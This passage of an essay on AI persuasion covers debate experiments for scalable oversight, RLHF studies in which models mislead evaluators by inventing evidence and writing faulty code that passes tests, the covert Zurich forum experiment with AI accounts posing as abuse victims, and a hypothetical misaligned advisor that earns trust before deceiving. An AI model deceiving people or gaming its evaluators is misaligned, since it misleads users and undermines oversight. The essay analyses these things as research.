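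The researchers made their persuaders stronger with best-of-n selection, the method the construction company used. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. When a persuader argued alone, more selection made it relatively better at defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate. In debates, more persuasive systems benefited more from defending the right answer, and judges became more accurate.

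These comparisons of weaker and stronger persuaders used AI judges. Debaters' persuasiveness also depended more on the model than on selection, so the improvement in debates reflects capability as well as optimization. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help.

The earlier model of argument strength shows why an opponent might make selection harmless or even useful. Suppose again that arguments for true claims have an average strength of 1, arguments for false claims an average of 0, and both a standard deviation of 1. If each side sends one draft and Ana believes the stronger, she is right 76% of the time. If each side sends the best of ten, she is right about 89% of the time, and with the best of two thousand, about 98%. Selection raises the average strength of both letters by the same amount, so the true side keeps its lead, and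 luck matters less because the best of many drafts varies less in strength than a single draft. Ana doesn't need to know how many drafts there were, as long as both sides wrote the same number.

An opponent can also supply what the other side left out, such as the speed cameras that may explain the fall in accidents. The better the residents search, the more likely they are to find a fact that undermines the company's case.

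But opposition can't help if arguments for false claims vary so much that the best of them are more persuasive than the best arguments for true claims. In the earlier invented example, where arguments for false claims have a standard deviation of 1.5, Ana is right 71% of the time when each side has one draft, but only about 11% of the time when each has two thousand. With that many drafts, opposition makes matters worse, because the false claim usually has the more persuasive argument and Ana sides with it.

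### When opposition fails

Khan and colleagues gave their judges a lot of protection. A single genuine quotation could expose a false answer, and the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. The researchers warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

A judge who can't follow the arguments is in a harder position. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much weaker AI models judge 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. After a five-round debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They did better, at 57.0%, when they read each model's explanation separately, without a debate. Stronger judges benefited more from the debates.

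Jiang and colleagues instead have the two models work together. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists the specific points of conflict, assesses which model has the better case on each, and keeps or changes its answer. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%. But the judges contributed very little, since the models nearly always reached agreement and, in the cases the researchers checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have been slightly more accurate, at 64.6%.

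They also tested whether selection for persuasion affected the result. On 126 graduate-level science questions, one of the two models wrote one, two or four messages in each round, and its partner picked the most persuasive. With one, two and four messages, judges' accuracy was 67.5%, 71.4% and 70.6% when GPT-4o wrote the extra messages, and 67.5%, 69.0% and 66.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. The largest difference was five questions, so selection had no clear effect.

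That is only mildly reassuring. The best of four messages is only about one standard deviation above average, far below the best of two thousand. The models were also free to change their answers, so a persuasive message could move them toward the right answer as well as away from it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the truth, and say that neither debate nor cooperation protects a judge from a dishonest model. The construction company would be unlikely to let its system concede that the bypass was dangerous.

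An opposing letter helps Ana most on claims she can check, such as how many accidents the police recorded last year. If the two sides disagree about a statistical model she can't follow, she may do no better than chance at judging who is right, even with a second letter.

### Persuasion that nobody intended

A neutral assistant could also become a persuader by accident. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more common. If raters sometimes mistake bad answers for good ones, training makes answers like those more common too. The developers have then selected the model's answers for how convincing they seem, even though nobody told it to persuade anyone.

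Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one. After training, the share of the models' work that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The trained question-answering model chose evidence selectively or made it up. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

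The programming model wasn't trained on human ratings, though. Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a human evaluator. That reward created an obvious incentive to ignore the harder tests.

The evidence for the whole effect now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may be responsible for much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

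One corrected experiment can't show that the effect never occurs, but we can no longer use the original figures to estimate its size. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those figures. Training on approval rewards correct answers where raters can recognise them and convincing ones where they can't, so it tracks the truth about as well as the raters do. Such training could even help. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF explains why their lone persuaders were initially good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones.

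Ana would find it hard to allow for this kind of optimization because, as with LaMDA, there is no client whose interest she could discount. If an assistant's training has gone wrong, it will lean towards whatever people like her tend to approve of, which may be what she already believes.

### Questions with no answer key

All these experiments depend on someone knowing which answers are right. Nobody can sort moral claims into right and wrong in the same way, so researchers can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the argument that saving a few lives justifies moving twelve households. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cautions that its results may not carry over to politics and ethics, where people hold strong views tied to their identity.

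Strong views would help only if they were usually correct. In the quiz experiments, confidence protected mainly the people who had the right answer, presumably because they often had good reasons for it. Confident people with wrong answers were nearly as easy to persuade as people who were unsure. If Ana keeps her view after hearing a moral argument, an observer can't tell whether she recognized a bad argument or ignored a good one. Ana won't get feedback that shows which she did, and no quotation can settle whether losing a home counts as an "inconvenience".

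Researchers could still learn something by having an AI system argue both sides. Suppose it tells one group of undecided voters that the town ought to build the bypass, and tells a similar group that the town ought not to. If it convinces 70% of each group, the ratio is 1 whichever side is right, and voters learn nothing from finding its argument convincing. If it convinces 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, the ratio is 2 if the town ought to build the bypass and one half if it ought not to, so nobody can say which it is without already knowing the right answer.

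## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Unlike voters, everyone in those experiments had agreed to read what a persuader wrote. Campaigns and governments have had access to persuasive AI for several years, so if it could change minds in ways that no human can, the effects should be visible by now, most likely in an election.

### Texting voters

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that a campaign loads a language model with approved material and tells it how to engage people. The bot can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in heavily Republican West Virginia, used it even though he is "personally pretty against AI", and found the decision perhaps the most complicated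 of his campaign.

Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The response rate had been similarly low in Wisconsin in April, when a group supporting Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court, had a virtual assistant text undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but nobody can say whether the assistant helped, because there was no comparison group of similar voters who got no texts.

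One vendor gives more favorable figures. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of the texting company Vector Political says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. But the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. These figures are consistent if Santalucia counts only exchanges of ten or more texts as conversations, since his percentages would then imply 12,500 to 50,000 conversations.

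These reply rates are poor evidence of how persuasive the AI was, because a person usually wrote the message that voters ignored. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI steps in once the recipient responds. Texting is also a weak channel, whoever writes the messages. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* puts the effect of ordinary text messages on turnout at 0.25 percentage points. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them.

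### Advertisements

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Tadepalli traces the $187 million figure to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The true figure is probably higher, because the project's staff find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, and so miss some (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

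AI-generated political ads don't seem to have helped the campaigns that ran them much. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) quotes Republican strategists who said, after heavy losses, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, and quotes no strategists claiming success. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (videos that show people doing or saying things they did not), won the US Senate race in Texas.

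Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages were changing minds, voters should have swung late towards the party that sent most of them, and the polls would have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That rules out a landslide caused by AI, but not much else. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and polls would already have picked up the effect of any ad that ran early enough. If the ads worked as well as ordinary ones, at the $200 a vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulation, $187 million would have won about 935,000 votes. More than 100 million people voted in each of the previous two midterms, so this would be under 1% of the total, and a four-point polling error could easily hide it.

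The spending total is also a poor measure of optimization. It would include an ad with AI pictures and a script that a consultant wrote in an afternoon, but could easily leave out one in which an actor read the best of two thousand AI scripts. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, suggests that ads with AI pictures can even backfire, and cites a May 2026 survey in which 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35% mostly bad. But viewers can hold AI against an ad only if they notice it, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

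Some Republicans have used AI in a way closer to the construction company's. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a platform that simulates a pool of voters with AI agents. A campaign can poll these agents or use them to predict how voters may respond to an ad. Aaru models the audience, as in the filtering step of the reply to the overgeneralization objection. Republicans who have used it say it represents an area's voters well and costs much less than polling. It could represent voters well and still be bad at picking the ad that changes their minds, just as someone can know exactly what Ana thinks about the bypass without knowing what would change her mind.

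### Influence operations

Covert propagandists have fewer scruples than campaigns and don't risk embarrassing a candidate. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report gained traction with real audiences. All scored 2 or lower on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that these accounts changed anyone's mind.

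Operators who have to fake replies to their own posts have failed to find an audience, so their failure is poor evidence of how persuasive the posts would have been to readers.

OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects. An operation that ran on another company's model or whose posts passed for ordinary opinion would not appear in its reports.

### Where people were willing to listen

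AI has done much better in the field with people who wanted an argument. Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum whose posts OpenAI used to test its models. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users by how often they changed people's minds. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where contractors only graded the arguments.

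The AI accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with had not agreed to be in an experiment and had no way to know they were in one. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch calls the test "arguably unethical", which is too mild for an experiment in which an AI told strangers about an invented rape to win an argument.

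The lies also make it hard to compare the AI's result with those of human advocates. Honest users of the forum could draw only on their own experience, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from inventing experiences, and a human liar might have done as well. Linch thinks the deception makes the test more realistic, because anybody using AI for harmful persuasion would lie too. That is a good reason to worry about the result, but it doesn't show that the AI had an ability people lack. Even with the lies, one user in fifty did better than the AI, so human and AI performance overlapped on the range test.

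AI makes this sort of lie easier to tell. Ana's lawyer can't write that a lorry killed his daughter, because half the town knows he has no children. An AI system with a thousand anonymous accounts could pose to each reader as whichever bereaved parent that reader would find most sympathetic.

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in their country's national election. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. Simon reports that the AI persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, as in the British experiment with 19 models. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that in the United States, the AI supporting Kamala Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21, and the one supporting Donald Trump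 changed one in 35. False information was as persuasive as true information.

Changing one vote in every 21 conversations would be an excellent result for any canvasser. But if all 10,000 people who replied to the Wisconsin assistant had had conversations as effective as those with the Harris AI, the 1.1 million texts would have changed only about 480 votes. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a million texts would have changed about 800. AI could therefore be several times as persuasive as an advertisement in every conversation and still have no noticeable effect on the results of a statewide election.

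### Ability and influence

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have signed up for a long conversation full of information, which suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. They also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they shut the door. On this account, the experimental setting produces the large effects, and there is no reason to expect them elsewhere.

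Simon accepts that the ability is real but calls it the easy part, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because most of the money is spent on reaching people.

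Linch places today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include capturing attention, building relationships, inventing new ideologies and deceiving people, as well as winning text conversations. This broad definition helps explain why Linch ranks AI lower than its victory over champion debaters would suggest. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, while admitting moderate uncertainty.

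The three disagree less than they appear to. Simon treats getting attention as an obstacle separate from the persuader's ability, while Linch includes it in that ability, so only Linch would count an unanswered text message as a poor performance. Linch's broader measure is more useful for predicting elections, but less useful for deciding how far Ana should trust an argument she has just read, because the argument already has her attention.

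The field evidence may also understate what AI could do, partly because campaigns have barely started using it. AAPC (2026), the trade association for American political consultants, surveyed its members and found that most still use AI for internal tasks. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had roughly fifty clients when NPR interviewed its chief executive in 2026. Vendors also told NPR that their clients are reluctant to disclose that they use AI, so somewhat more campaigns may be using it than anyone has counted.

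Campaigns that use AI also restrict it. They give their bots approved material, and the Wisconsin assistant relied solely on data from the group that ran it. This makes sense, since a bot that says something false or horrible in a candidate's name could lose more votes than it wins. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant. A less careful persuader would face fewer of these restraints, though OpenAI tries to disrupt covert operations that use its models.

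The models may also be able to persuade better than anyone has yet made them. Linch notes that researchers face practical and ethical limits on how hard they can push an AI to persuade. The debunking argument is about AI that searches through thousands of possible replies before sending one, and neither CBS News nor NPR describes a bot that does this.

These explanations are reasonable for 2026, but they will get weaker if campaigns use AI widely for several more elections and still see no large effects. The absence of large effects so far is already slight evidence against one possible difference in kind, that a few sentences from an AI could flip people's opinions the way Rowhammer flips bits. Such sentences would need little of anyone's attention, so low reply rates would hardly matter. But the midterms were a weak test of whether AI can find them, because people wrote most of the opening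 texts.

### When people ask the AI

Ana might never answer a text about the bypass but still ask the AI assistant on her phone whether to vote for it. She would then be giving it the attention that campaigns spend most of their money trying to get, and she probably trusts it, since she chose to ask it. The experiments are a fairly good guide to this conversation because of the same conditions that make them a poor guide to canvassing.

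People already have many such conversations. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. The estimate may be too high, because a public relations firm commissioned the research from an AI-marketing company, and both benefit if campaigns take chatbots seriously. But even a tenth of it, 65,000 questions a week, would be more than six times the number of replies the Wisconsin assistant got in its whole campaign.

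Asking an AI questions can benefit people. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to talk with a chatbot about where the parties stood on the voters' own priorities. They found big effects on knowledge. The voters gave the chatbot their attention and trust, and they learned from it because its designers had built it to inform them.

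*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a hypothetical example of the opposite case. A politician dismisses an AI advisor's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spends hours helping to repair the damage, and the politician concludes that it is right to listen when the AI pushes back. Later, the AI presents evidence for a drastic decision over the course of a month. The politician remembers times when the AI was wrong, but it is still the smartest advisor available.

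Relying on someone's record is usually sensible, and the experiments with advisors who were always right or always wrong show that people do it when they get feedback. But a good record doesn't protect against an advisor that is honest about small things and waits to deceive people about a large one. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that her assistant is like this. It correctly diagnoses a fault in her boiler, then finds a mistake in her tax return. An honest assistant would have done the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time, and after a hundred such answers the chance is still 5%.

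Human confidence tricksters build trust in the same way, so the method isn't new. But a trickster has to spend months on each victim and can keep up only a few such friendships at once. One AI model can be the trusted advisor of millions of people who never replied to a campaign text, including most of the others who will vote on the bypass.
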